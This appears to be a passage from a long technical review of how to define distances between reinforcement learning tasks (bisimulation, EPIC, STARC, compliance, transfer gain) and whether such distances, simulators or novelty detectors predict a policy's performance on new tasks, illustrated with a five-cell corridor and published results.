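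Computing the abstract-state bound requires a list of abstract states. A trained network turns each history into thousands of continuous numbers, and no established procedure converts these into such a list. The bound also weights errors by how often the optimal policy would visit each state in the test task, and nobody knows those frequencies before solving that task.

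## How can the distance between two tasks be defined?

A theorem about test tasks that differ from training tasks requires a number for how much they differ. A researcher also needs this number to predict whether a robot's policy will cope with a new floor before risking the robot on it. When a list of parameters describes each task, the simplest measure is the distance between the parameters, which Chapman and colleagues used in their bound.

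### The gap between parameters

If two instances have contexts c and c′, each a list of numbers, the Euclidean distance between them is

√(Σ_i (c_i − c′_i)²).

Anyone can compute the difference between two tasks' parameter values without running an episode, but the result depends on the units. HalfCheetah, the running robot in Packer and colleagues' experiments, has a default torso density of 1,000 and a default joint friction of 0.8. Raising the density to 1,250 gives a distance of 250, while lowering the friction to 0.2 gives a distance of 0.6. If the densities are in kilograms per cubic metre, converting them to grams per cubic centimetre shrinks the first distance to 0.25, which makes it the smaller of the two even though the tasks are the same.

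Dividing each gap by the parameter's typical range removes the units, but the researcher has to choose that range. With the ranges from Packer and colleagues' random version, 500 for density and 0.6 for friction, the two distances become 0.5 and 1. A researcher who expected densities to vary by only 100 would get 2.5 and 1, which reverses the order again. Equal gaps in one parameter can also have very different effects. In MountainCar, changing the engine power from 0.1 to −0.1 reverses the controls, while an equal change from 1.1 to 0.9 only weakens the engine.

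Nearby seeds do not give similar mazes, so the difference between two seeds is not a useful measure of the distance between their mazes. That distance has to be based on the mazes themselves.

### Two changes to a corridor

Visús, García and Fernández (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, sort existing similarity measures into two groups. Model-based measures compare the parts of two MDPs, such as their transitions and rewards. Performance-based measures compare what agents learn in each MDP or how much reward they obtain. García, Visús and Fernández (2022) expanded the taxonomy in *A taxonomy for similarity metrics between Markov decision processes*. Both versions define distance loosely, as any non-negative number that is lower for more similar tasks. It need not satisfy the rules for a metric, such as being the same in both directions, as long as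 it can rank tasks.

Most of this work concerns transfer learning, where an agent reuses what it learned in a source task to do better in a target task. In zero-shot testing, the source is a training instance, the target is a test instance, and the agent reuses its policy unchanged.

A small example shows how easily a ranking of tasks by distance can go wrong. A corridor has five cells, and the agent can move left or right, so there are ten state-action pairs. The agent starts in the middle, and the episode ends when it enters either end cell. In the source instance, entering the right end gives a reward of 1, so the best policy is always to move right. The first target instance moves the reward to the left end, where the old policy never collects it. The second keeps the reward at the right end but raises it to 3, so the old policy is still optimal.

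A simple model-based measure is the mean squared difference between the rewards,

d = (1/n) Σ_s Σ_a (R₁(s, a) − R₂(s, a))²,

where n is the number of state-action pairs. Moving the reward changes two of the ten pairs by 1 each, so the distance is 2/10 = 0.2. Raising it changes one pair by 2, so the distance is 4/10 = 0.4. The change that ruins the policy therefore counts as half as large as the change that does it no harm.

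### Bisimulation

The most thoroughly studied model-based measures start from distances between individual states. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. Two states fail this test if even one probability differs slightly. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) therefore replaced it with a distance that grows gradually with the differences in rewards and transition probabilities.

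They defined it for states of the same MDP. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, analyse a version for a state s in one MDP and a state s′ in another:

d(s, s′) = max_a { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ W(P₁(·|s, a), P₂(·|s′, a); d) }.

P₁ and P₂ are the probability distributions over the next state, and W is the Wasserstein distance, also called the Kantorovich distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, W is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved multiplied by the distance d between the states it moves between. The definition is circular because W depends on d, but one can solve it by setting every distance to zero and applying the formula repeatedly until the distances converge.

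In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the distance between the two middle cells is 0.9 if the reward moves and 1.8 if it rises to 3. This is the same misleading order as before, because the bisimulation distance depends on how much reward is available, and tripling a reward changes that greatly without changing which action is best. Tao and colleagues prove that d(s, s′) is never smaller than the difference between the best possible returns from s and s′. When the reward rises to 3, the two are equal, because the best discounted return from the middle rises from 0.9 to 2.7, a difference of 1.8.

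A variant called lax bisimulation lets an action in one instance match a different action in the other. The corridor with the reward on the left is a mirror image of the source, so each cell has an exact match and the distance is zero. Zero is the correct distance for an agent that knows to swap left and right, but a policy that keeps going right earns no reward in the mirrored corridor.

*Measuring the Distance Between Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2016) proposes two ways to combine distances between states into one distance between instances. The Hausdorff metric finds each state's nearest counterpart in the other instance and takes the largest of these distances. The Kantorovich metric matches the two sets of states so that the weighted average distance is as small as possible. Suppose 99 of 100 states have an exact partner and the last pair is 5 apart. The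 Hausdorff distance is 5, while the Kantorovich distance with equal weights is 0.05. According to García and colleagues, in Song and colleagues' experiments the Kantorovich metric could screen out source tasks that would have harmed learning, but the Hausdorff metric could not. Neither metric gives extra weight to the states that the policy visits.

Tao and colleagues also prove a limit on what a transferred policy can lose. If the policy is optimal in the source and each target state borrows the action of a matching source state, the loss is at most

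2/(1 − γ) · max d,

where the maximum is over the matched pairs. For the corridor with the moved reward and γ = 0.9, this comes to 20, although no policy there can earn more than 1. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, every matched pair would have to be less than 0.005 apart. In random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, this limit held consistently, while Song and colleagues' measure, which was not designed as a guarantee, was often smaller than the actual loss.

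Bisimulation needs the complete transition and reward functions of both instances and a list of all their states. Estimating the transition probabilities takes many samples. By Tao and colleagues' formula, being 95% sure of an error below 0.1 in the five-cell corridor would take about 37 million samples for each state-action pair in the worst case. Far fewer would do in practice, but the worst-case number grows with the square of the number of states. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) gives approximations that work from samples or train a network, but only for environments without randomness.

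### Comparing recorded steps

Other model-based measures work with records of individual steps. Compliance is the average probability that the source would have produced the steps recorded in the target. For a step from s to s′ with action a and reward r, this probability is

P(step) = T₁(s′|s, a) · R₁(r|s, a),

where T₁ and R₁ are the source's probabilities for the next state and the reward. Averaging over n recorded steps gives the compliance Λ, and Visús and colleagues suggest 1 − Λ as a distance. It requires steps from the target and either the source's true probabilities or good estimates of them.

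In the corridor, the agent can make six different moves from the three inner cells. If each appears once in the record, moving the reward makes two of the six impossible under the source, so the distance is 0.33. Raising the reward makes only one impossible, so the distance is 0.17. Compliance therefore ranks the two changes correctly. But if the target instead subtracted 0.01 from the reward at every step, all six moves would have rewards that the source never gives. The distance would be 1, the maximum, even though going right would still be optimal.

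This measure can also place a task with randomness closer to a different task than to itself. Suppose that on a slippery floor each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise the agent slides to one particular neighbouring square. If the source and target are both this slippery maze, 80% of recorded steps have probability 0.8 and 20% have probability 0.2, so compliance is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and the distance is 0.32. If the target floor isn't slippery, every step has probability 0.8 and the distance is only 0.2.

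Transition-model error avoids probabilities. One trains a model M on steps from one instance to predict the next state, then measures its average error on n steps from the other:

d = (1/n) Σ_k ‖s′_k − M(s_k, a_k)‖.

Suppose a new floor shifts a robot by one millimetre at each step. A perfect model of the old floor would have an error of one millimetre, but the total variation distance used in the simulation lemma would already be at its maximum. García and colleagues find measures like transition-model error attractive because they need only recorded steps, which a cautious policy can collect without trying anything dangerous.

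The error still depends on the units of the state, and an error of one millimetre may or may not be enough to make a robot trip. It also leaves out rewards. Both changes to the corridor have a transition-model error of zero because every move leads to the same cell as before. García and colleagues recommend adding the reward to the recorded steps.

### Distances between rewards

The mean squared difference fails in the corridor because it depends on the scale of the rewards. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that two reward functions can be arbitrarily far apart by such measures and still rank all policies identically, or be almost equal and rank them in opposite order. If the right end of the corridor gives a reward of 0.01 in one instance and −0.01 in another, the mean squared difference is only 0.00004, but the best policy for the first instance is the worst for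 the second.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces EPIC, a distance designed to ignore changes that never affect which policy is best. One such change is multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Another is potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path these additions cancel except at the beginning and the end, so over a long enough run they add the same amount to every policy's return from a given starting state.

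EPIC first converts each reward function to a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of transitions, and the distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

This distance runs from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for exactly opposite ones. Raising the corridor's reward from 1 to 3 now gives a distance of 0. Moving the reward to the other end of the corridor gives about 0.77 if each of the six possible moves has equal weight.

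Gleave and colleagues prove that a low EPIC distance limits how much return an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward, provided the chosen distribution covers the transitions that the relevant policies make. But a large distance doesn't imply a large loss. In one of their 3 × 3 grids, two reward functions called Path and Cliff are 0.27 apart and have the same best policy when every move succeeds. The best policies differ only when the agent may slip, because one reward function heavily penalises falling off a cliff beside the route.

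EPIC also can't detect changes in the transitions. If the left and right controls of the corridor are swapped and the reward depends only on which cell the agent enters, the EPIC distance is 0 and the old policy walks to the wrong end. García and colleagues mention that reward distances also don't reflect how far a goal has moved. If a maze differs from the training maze only in the position of the goal, the distance is the same whether the goal has moved by one square or to the far side, although an agent that reaches the old goal might easily stumble on a new one next to it.

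Computing EPIC exactly requires the reward for every combination of state, action and next state. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this is practical only in small environments. Some of these combinations are jumps between distant states that could never occur, and a learned reward function may give meaningless values for them.

Skalse and colleagues' own family of distances, STARC, takes the environment's transitions into account. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower limits on the worst loss that can result from optimising one reward in place of the other. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random MDPs with 32 states. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Changing how EPIC measures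 the size of a reward function and the gap between two of them had a larger effect, reducing its correlation to 0.052.

These results are strong, but they apply only to instances that share their transitions and differ in reward. They don't give a distance between a dry floor and an icy one, whose transitions differ. Distances estimated from samples can also be far off in more realistic environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two reward functions whose true distance was zero, although the estimates still ranked four altered reward functions in the expected order.

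### Comparing what agents learn

Two instances can give the same immediate rewards in a state but have different best actions there. In the middle of the corridor, neither action gives an immediate reward, whichever end has the reward. With γ = 0.9, going right from there has a value of 0.9 in the source and 0.729 in the instance with the reward on the left, where the agent would have to turn round. Chai, Chen and Fan (2025), in *Deep Transfer Q-Learning for Offline Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, split such differences into the difference in immediate reward, which is zero here, and the difference in the value of what follows. The second part is difficult to learn or check because nobody observes future value directly.

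Some performance-based measures compare the Q-values learned in the two instances, where Q(s, a) is the return an agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. One measure is the mean squared difference between these Q-values, which requires training an agent in each instance. In the corridor, it does no better than the reward difference, giving a distance of 0.21 when the reward moves and 1.46 when it rises. Another measure counts the states whose highest Q-value is the same in both instances. It produces the same wrong ranking, because three of the five states match when the reward moves and only two match when it rises.

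Another way to define the distance is to train a network on each task and compare their weights, for example by the angle between the two weight vectors. But networks that behave identically can appear far apart by this measure, because swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, rearranges the weights without changing what the network computes.

The most direct performance-based measure is transfer gain, which is how much learning the source task helps an agent in the target task. García and colleagues list several versions, including improvements in initial performance, final performance, total reward and the time needed to reach a stable level. They report general agreement that transfer gain is the best measure of similarity. However, the versions can give different results. For example, if an agent would eventually master the target from scratch, the gain in final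 performance is zero even when the source and target are identical.

For a policy that gets no further training, the improvement at the start is the relevant version. It is closely related to the return the policy loses compared with the best policy for the target. By that standard, the measures give the following results for the two changes to the corridor.

| Measure | Reward moved to the left end | Reward raised to 3 |
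|---|---|---|
| Mean squared reward difference | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Bisimulation distance between middle cells | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 1 − compliance | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Transition-model error | 0 | 0 |
| EPIC distance | 0.77 | 0 |
| Mean squared Q-value difference | 0.21 | 1.46 |
| Return lost by the old policy | 1 | 0 |

A measure's ability to get the order right doesn't depend on whether it can be computed before the test. The Q-value difference requires training in both instances, yet it is further off than the plain reward difference. EPIC requires only the two reward functions and gets the order right, but it would fail if the controls were swapped instead.

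### Cheap measures and informative ones

A distance is most useful if one can calculate it before the test and it tracks how well the policy will do, but it is hard to have both. García and colleagues knew of no theoretical guarantee that the closest source task under a model-based measure is close enough to help. Transfer gain tracks performance by definition, but one has to run at least part of the transfer experiment to measure it. One can't calculate the return lost by a policy without knowing the best achievable return in the test instance.

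More information about the test instance doesn't remove this difficulty. Computing the bisimulation distance requires the test instance's complete transition and reward functions, but anyone who has those can simulate the policy there and measure its return directly. The distance has the advantage of covering every policy with one calculation, but this can also make it very pessimistic, because it has to allow for policies that visit the states where the two instances differ most.

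García and colleagues describe a compromise for agents that have several stored policies, which is to try each policy for a few episodes in the new instance and favour those with the highest average reward. This takes much less work than training a new policy. But the average reward is a small sample of the test result that the distance was supposed to predict, so it can't help someone who needs an answer before the agent acts in the new instance. García and colleagues conclude that there is probably no single best measure for all problems and all methods of transfer.

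### From two instances to a training set

All these measures compare one instance with another, but researchers usually train a policy on hundreds of instances, so they have to choose how to combine the distances. Suppose four training floors have friction 0.59, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the test floor has 0.6. The nearest training floor is 0.01 away and the average distance is about 0.38. In a second training set, with friction 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, every floor is 0.1 away, so the nearest and average distances are both 0.1. The first set is therefore closer to the test floor by nearest distance, but the second is closer by average distance.

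The average distance from a new level to the training levels has a serious flaw when the same procedural generator produces both. Its expected value does not depend on the number of training levels, whichever distance measure is used. Yet in the CoinRun experiment, increasing the number of training levels from 500 to 16,000 raised IMPALA's success rate on new levels from 80% to 98%. The distance to the nearest training level is more promising because adding levels can only reduce it or leave it unchanged.

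But the distance to the nearest training instance doesn't show where the other training instances are. In Kirk and colleagues' example of friction and gravity, the training contexts lie along two sides of a square, with one value fixed at 1 and the other between 0.5 and 1. A test with both values at 0.5 combines values that each appeared in training, while a test with friction 1.5 and gravity 1 has a friction value above any in training, yet both are 0.5 away from the nearest training context.

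A third option is to measure coverage, for example as the share of test instances that have a training instance within some radius. This suits a whole test set better than a single instance, but the result depends on the radius, and a large enough radius gives 100% coverage for any training set.

### Direction and policy

Transfer can work well from one instance to another but badly in reverse. In the earlier example of a robot on rough and icy floors, walking fast earned 10 on a rough floor and 0 on ice, while walking slowly earned 6 on either. A policy trained only on ice walks slowly and earns 4 less than the best policy on a rough floor, while one trained only on a rough floor walks fast and earns 6 less than the best policy on ice. No symmetric distance can equal both losses, and Tao and colleagues prove that their distance between states is symmetric.

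Depending on how state distances are combined, the distance between two tasks can again differ by direction. Tao and colleagues' limit on the loss uses the largest distance from any target state to its nearest source state. If a training building contains an exact, closed-off copy of a one-room test building, every test state has an exact match, so this distance is zero. In the other direction it is positive, because the training building's other rooms have no exact match in the test building.

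The distance can also depend on the policy. Castro proposed a version of bisimulation for a particular policy, and Tao and colleagues extend this to pairs of MDPs. It replaces the maximum over actions with an average over the actions that the policy takes:

d_π(s, s′) = |R₁^π(s) − R₂^π(s′)| + γ W(P₁^π(·|s), P₂^π(·|s′); d_π).

R^π and P^π are the average reward and the next-state probabilities under policy π. When the corridor's reward rises to 3, the middle cells are 1.8 apart for a policy that always goes right and 0 apart for one that always goes left, because the left-going policy never collects the reward. A moved wall that the policy never goes near would also add nothing to this distance. The distance bounds how much the policy's return can change, but it has no sign, so the rise in return from 0.9 to 2.7 counts the same as a fall of 1.8 would.

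A measure whose formula doesn't include a policy may still be estimated from data that a policy produced. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a maze and a deceptive reward function they called Mirage. Mirage matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where the reward is higher than at the real goal. They estimated the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward from three sets of recorded steps.

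| Source of the recorded steps | EPIC distance |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.017 |
| Expert policy | 0.00005 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.397 |

Agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, measured by the true reward, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. The random agent rarely reached the deceptive spot because a wall was in the way, and the expert had no reason to go there. The mixture often got round the wall and then wandered, which produced the steps that revealed the difference.

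## Can a measured distance predict performance on a new task?

A forecast based on the distance between tasks needs to be more accurate for some decisions than for others. Suppose it gives three policies success rates of 90%, 80% and 70% on a new task, but their actual rates are 50%, 40% and 30%. Someone using the forecast to pick the best policy would choose correctly, but someone deciding whether any of them is reliable enough to use would be badly misled. Most of the evidence so far concerns choosing between policies, which is the easier problem.

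### Choosing a policy for a new assembly task

The most direct comparison of distance with performance comes from robotic assembly. In *SRSA*, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2025) used 100 simulated tasks in which a robot arm inserts a plug into a matching socket. Each task had differently shaped parts and its own policy. They set 10 tasks aside for testing and kept the policies for the other 90 as a library. For each test task, they picked one policy from the library and ran it without further training. They repeated this for three different splits of the tasks.

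Neural networks summarised each task in 160 numbers. Of these, 96 describe the shapes of the parts, 32 describe how the parts respond to the robot's movements, and 32 describe the actions that solve the task. Nobody knows in advance which actions solve a new task, so Guo and colleagues instead used recordings of the robot pulling the plug out of the socket, which is easy to program.

The simplest way to choose a policy for a new task is to take the one whose training task has the closest numbers. Guo and colleagues also trained a small network to predict success rates. They ran each of the 90 library policies on each of the 90 library tasks, 8,100 pairs in all, and recorded the success rate of each pair over 1,000 episodes. The network learned to predict this rate from the numbers for the policy's training task and the task it was run on. For a new task, it predicts the success rate of each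 policy, and the researchers choose the policy with the highest prediction. The table shows the percentage success rates of the chosen policies, averaged over the ten test tasks.

| How the policy was chosen | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Euclidean (L2) distance | 51.6 | 47.1 | 35.3 |
| Smallest sum of absolute differences (L1) | 50.8 | 49.0 | 35.0 |
| Highest cosine similarity | 52.6 | 46.5 | 36.1 |
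| Trained predictor | 62.7 | 53.7 | 44.9 |

The predictor beats the best distance by about 10, 5 and 9 points in the three splits. Its results had standard deviations of 2.4 to 5.7 points over three training runs, so its 5-point lead in the second split is uncertain.

All four methods start from the same 160 numbers, which don't measure how much a given difference between tasks will lower a policy's success rate. The predictor learns this from past transfer results. In one test task, the lower part of the plug was thin and had to go only a short way into the socket. Matching by overall shape selected a policy that succeeded 61.1% of the time, while the predictor selected one trained on a similarly narrow plug, which succeeded 76.7% of the time. In another case, a policy trained on parts of exactly the right shape but with a friction value of 0.5 instead of 10 succeeded 88.9% of the time.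 The policy the predictor selected was trained with a closer friction value and succeeded 93.2% of the time.

Collecting the past results takes a lot of computing time. Testing one policy on one task took 20 minutes on a graphics processor, or roughly 3,000 hours for all pairs of 100 tasks. Guo and colleagues would have preferred to predict how well each policy does after further training on the new task, but estimated that collecting those results would take 200,000 hours.

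The success rates in the table show that the predictor chooses policies fairly well, but not whether its predicted rates are accurate. To choose a policy for fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues ran the five with the highest predictions for 100 episodes each on the new task and kept the best. The test was also slightly easier than it would be with entirely new parts, because the networks that produce the 160 numbers had trained on shapes and recordings from all 100 tasks, including the test tasks.

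The method works poorly when nothing in the library resembles the new task. On five such tasks, policies chosen from a library of 10 succeeded between 0.2% and 39.1% of the time. A library of 90 improved the result on all five, but on one of them the success rate fell from 27.5% with 50 policies to 18.1% with 90. If the larger library still contained the earlier policies, the method did not select the better one available. Guo and colleagues did not try assemblies that need a twisting motion, such as screwing a nut onto a bolt, so how widely the predictor applies is unknown even within assembly.

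### Loss that grows with the change in a parameter

When tasks differ in a known parameter, the parameter gap itself can serve as the forecast. Cho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a policy loses return in proportion to that gap:

J(π_x, x) − J(π_x, x′) = θ|x − x′|.

Here π_x is a policy trained at parameter value x, x′ is the value in the new task and θ is a slope. If θ is 0.2 per metre, a policy that scores 0.9 with a 1-metre pole should score 0.8 with a 1.5-metre pole. This equation is an empirical guess, unlike Chapman and colleagues' bound for smooth physics. Cho and colleagues use it to choose a few tasks to train on when they can't train on all of them.

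In many tasks, the correlation between the loss assumed from the parameter gap and the measured loss was between 0.3 and 0.5. It was above 0.6 in eco-driving, where the agent controls cars near traffic lights to save energy, and close to 0 in HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. A correlation of 0.4 means that a straight-line forecast accounts for only 16% of the variance in the loss. The parameter gap therefore predicts the loss only weakly in most of these tasks, and hardly at all in HalfCheetah.

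The method built on the linear assumption still worked moderately well. Cho and colleagues trained 15 policies per problem and scored each task by the policy that did best on it. Over 12 control problems, the average normalised score was 0.900, compared with 0.890 for training on 15 random tasks and 0.930 for a selection made with every transfer result known in advance. The method therefore achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over random selection. It even beat random selection slightly in all three HalfCheetah problems, so its success is poor evidence for the linear assumption. The method also estimates how well training will go at each parameter value, which may account for much of the benefit.

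Zhou, Cho and Wu (2026), in *Structure Detection for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to three parameters at once. They split the score of a policy trained on task x and tested on task y into four parts:

J(π_x, y) = C + f(x) + g(y) + h(x, y).

C is the overall average, f(x) is the general quality of the policy, g(y) reflects how easy the test task is, and h(x, y) is the effect of the mismatch between the training and test tasks, which is zero when they are the same. A distance can account only for h, so two test tasks equally far from the training task will have different scores if one is harder for every policy.

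In pole balancing, a walking robot and a crop-management simulator, Zhou and colleagues found that f was nearly constant and h fell roughly in a straight line as the parameters moved apart. The score then equals J(π_y, y), the score of a policy trained on the new task itself, minus the distance. Predicting the score therefore requires knowing J(π_y, y), which normally means training on the new task.

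The pattern broke down in IntersectionZoo, an eco-driving benchmark. The table shows what happened when Zhou and colleagues chose training tasks in different ways.

| How training tasks were chosen | Walking robot | IntersectionZoo |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.805 | 0.529 |
| By distance alone | 0.832 | 0.488 |
| By Cho and colleagues' method | 0.807 | 0.584 |
| By switching between the last two | 0.826 | 0.568 |
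| With all transfer results known | 0.863 | 0.631 |

Choosing a policy by distance alone helped with the walking robot but did worse than chance in IntersectionZoo, even though Cho and colleagues found their strongest correlation in eco-driving. This may be because choosing by distance alone assumes that all policies are equally good, whereas Cho and colleagues' equation allows some to be better than others everywhere. Varying three parameters together may also have made the losses less regular.

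The switching method chooses whether to rely on distance based on how the policies trained so far score on all the target tasks, so it can't make that choice before any testing. Both studies also fit a separate model to each family. Cho and colleagues explicitly limit their claims to variants within one domain, such as different intersections for the same traffic-signal problem.

### Distances between learned embeddings

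Many tasks have no convenient parameter. A network can instead compute a task embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a task from a record of what happened in it. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind called MetaSTAR. Its network learns from recordings to predict what comes next, including rewards. An extra training objective makes the embeddings of recordings from the same task more similar and those from different tasks less similar. The policy receives the embedding as an additional input.

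Qian and colleagues measured the Euclidean distances between MetaSTAR's embeddings of unseen tasks in which a simulated cheetah has to run at a target velocity between 0 and 3, with sparse rewards. Tasks with similar target velocities had similar embeddings, and the distance tended to grow with the velocity gap. This pattern was less clear with four older methods. MetaSTAR had evidently extracted the target velocity from experience, which is useful when nobody can supply the parameter. But a distance that follows a parameter gap can predict performance better than the gap itself only where the two differ.

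Qian and colleagues compared the distances with target velocities rather than with returns. Their results in a version of the environment with frequent rewards suggest why returns might not match the distances. The table gives average returns for three methods, and values closer to zero are better.

| Method | In-distribution velocities | Out-of-distribution velocities |
|---|---|---|
| MetaSTAR | −53 | −107 |
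| UNICORN | −68 | −110 |
| FOCAL | −164 | −115 |

All three methods used the same tasks, so the gap in target velocity was the same for each. MetaSTAR's return became twice as negative on the unfamiliar velocities, while FOCAL's average return improved, although its runs varied widely. No number calculated from the tasks alone could have predicted both changes.

Computing an embedding also requires recorded experience in the new task, so the agent or someone else must already have acted there. Qian and colleagues tested goals outside the training range but trained separately for each environment, so their distances don't cover changes such as replacing the cheetah with a different robot. The assembly experiment comes closest to testing whether embedding distance predicts performance, because Guo and colleagues' 160 numbers were also learned. In that experiment, the trained predictor predicted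 performance better than any of the distances.

### Scoring progress towards the goal

*Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) measures how an agent behaves on new tasks rather than how far those tasks are from the training tasks. The tasks come in numbered sequences, in which the start, the goal or both move by a fixed step from one task to the next. In one sequence, a car has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and its starting point shifts sideways with each task.

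The measure uses a certificate, a function C(s, i) that assigns a number to state s in task i. A planner supplies successful and unsuccessful example runs for the first four or five tasks, and a network learns a function with these properties:

- C is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones.
- C falls at every step of a successful run until the run reaches the goal.
- C at the goal of one task is higher than at the start of the next task.

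A run that follows these rules must reach its goal, because C can't keep falling by a minimum amount and stay above zero forever. Subramanian and colleagues then tested several learning algorithms on 6 or 15 unseen tasks per environment and measured the share of states in which each agent broke the rules. In all their experiments, agents with fewer violations solved more tasks.

This agreement comes partly from how violations are counted. Once an agent hits an obstacle, every later step counts as a violation, so failing a task raises the score meant to indicate failure. The agent also has to attempt the test tasks before anyone can count violations, and by then its success or failure is already visible. The certificate may still help show where a run went wrong, and it might distinguish failing agents by how close they came to succeeding.

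Subramanian and colleagues' theorem covers only the example runs. The certificate is itself a neural network, and its rules could be wrong on the unfamiliar inputs of later tasks. The researchers trained a new certificate for each sequence of tasks and did not apply one to a different sequence.

### Rehearsing in a simulator

If a simulator of the new task exists, the success rate in simulation can serve as the forecast. Several recent projects have compared simulated success rates with results on real robots. *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a network that generates what the robot would see after each action. The paper replayed the tests behind RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-robot results, for eight policies. The simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.989. Even with only eight policies, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.94 to 0.998. The correlation rose with the number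 of simulated trials.

A high correlation does not guarantee an accurate forecast. Predicted success rates of 90%, 80% and 70% for policies that actually achieve 50%, 40% and 30% have a correlation of exactly 1. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds that correlation can be unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. Researchers therefore often report a second measure, mean maximum rank violation. *SimFoundry* (2026) defines it as the largest difference in real score between a policy and any other policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, averaged over all policies.

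Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 78% and 30%. If the simulator ranks the first two in the wrong order, the measure is (2 + 2 + 0)/3, or about 1.3 points. If it ranks the last two in the wrong order, the measure is (0 + 48 + 48)/3 = 32 points. An ordinary rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases, although only the second mistake could lead someone to pick a much worse policy. But this measure is also zero for the forecasts that are 40 points too high.

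Evidence on actual success rates is more mixed. *WorldComposer* (2026) tested four policies on three tasks at several levels of unfamiliarity. Simulated and real success rates were nearly equal, with a correlation of 0.91. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compared the two rates for successive versions of policies during training. For one policy that packed toys, both rates peaked after 5,000 training iterations and had dropped sharply by 7,000. In some other cases, the simulator reproduced the trend in real success rates but not their level. Part of the discrepancy may be noise, since each version had only 16 to 27 test episodes. With 20 episodes and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points.

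Such comparisons are hard because someone has to recreate the simulated scene in reality, or the real scene in simulation. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) made the comparison for one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two of its three policies succeeded in both settings, and the third failed in both.

These results don't automatically carry over to reinforcement learning. The policies in *WorldComposer*, for example, learned by copying demonstrations. A policy that learns by trial and error in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, which would make its simulated score too high. Guo and colleagues provide a small test with policies trained by reinforcement learning. In simulation, policies that started from the library averaged 82.6% on ten tasks, and policies trained from scratch averaged 69.4%. On a real robot, with five of those tasks and ten trials each, the first group succeeded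 in 45 of 50 trials and the second in 27. The order was the same in simulation, but the difference was much smaller, although the two sets of figures come from different stages of training and different numbers of tasks.

A correlation across policies measures how well a simulator predicts which policies do better, whereas a distance is meant to predict how a policy's success changes from task to task. If one policy is better than another at everything, a simulator can rank them correctly without being able to predict those changes. *WorldComposer* comes closest to testing whether the changes can be predicted, because it varied how unfamiliar the conditions were.

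### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to detect observations unlike those in training and treat them as a warning. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) presents a very simple detector that uses the average of the observations in an episode and a measure of their similarity to a summary of the training data. It matched or beat more elaborate detectors with about 600 times less computation.

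A detector's design affects which anomalies it finds. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. Different detectors worked best for a stuck actuator and for altered dynamics, and the best one for altered dynamics was slow to detect them. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a new signal based on how much more likely each step is forwards than backwards, and found that it did not improve detection. The paper recommends testing detectors on kinds of anomaly that nobody used in developing them, since researchers can otherwise tune their detectors to a public list.

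A detector can correctly identify a change that does not reduce an agent's return. Suppose the background colour changes in 100 episodes and a policy that ignores colour still succeeds in 95. A detector that flags all 100 has found every anomaly, but using its flags to predict failure would be wrong 95 times. An agent can also fail when nothing looks unusual. In CoinRun, a level with the coin in an unusual place may look ordinary on every screen while the agent runs past the coin. An agent's own estimate of its future return is not a safe substitute for a detector. In the Amidar experiments described earlier, those estimates were consistently too high in unfamiliar states.

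*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tries to flag only the unfamiliar observations that are likely to harm performance. It looks for novelty in the policy's internal representation of what the robot sees, so changes to the image that don't affect this representation aren't flagged. To measure novelty, it trains a network on a few successful runs to reproduce the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialised network. The trained network's errors are small on familiar inputs and tend to be large on new ones. The method combines these errors, summed over a short stretch of time, with a measure of how uncertain the policy is about its next actions. It needs no examples of failure, but it gives a warning only while the robot is running, which may be early enough to stop the robot but is too late to help decide whether to deploy it.

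## What changes when the policy is a large language model?

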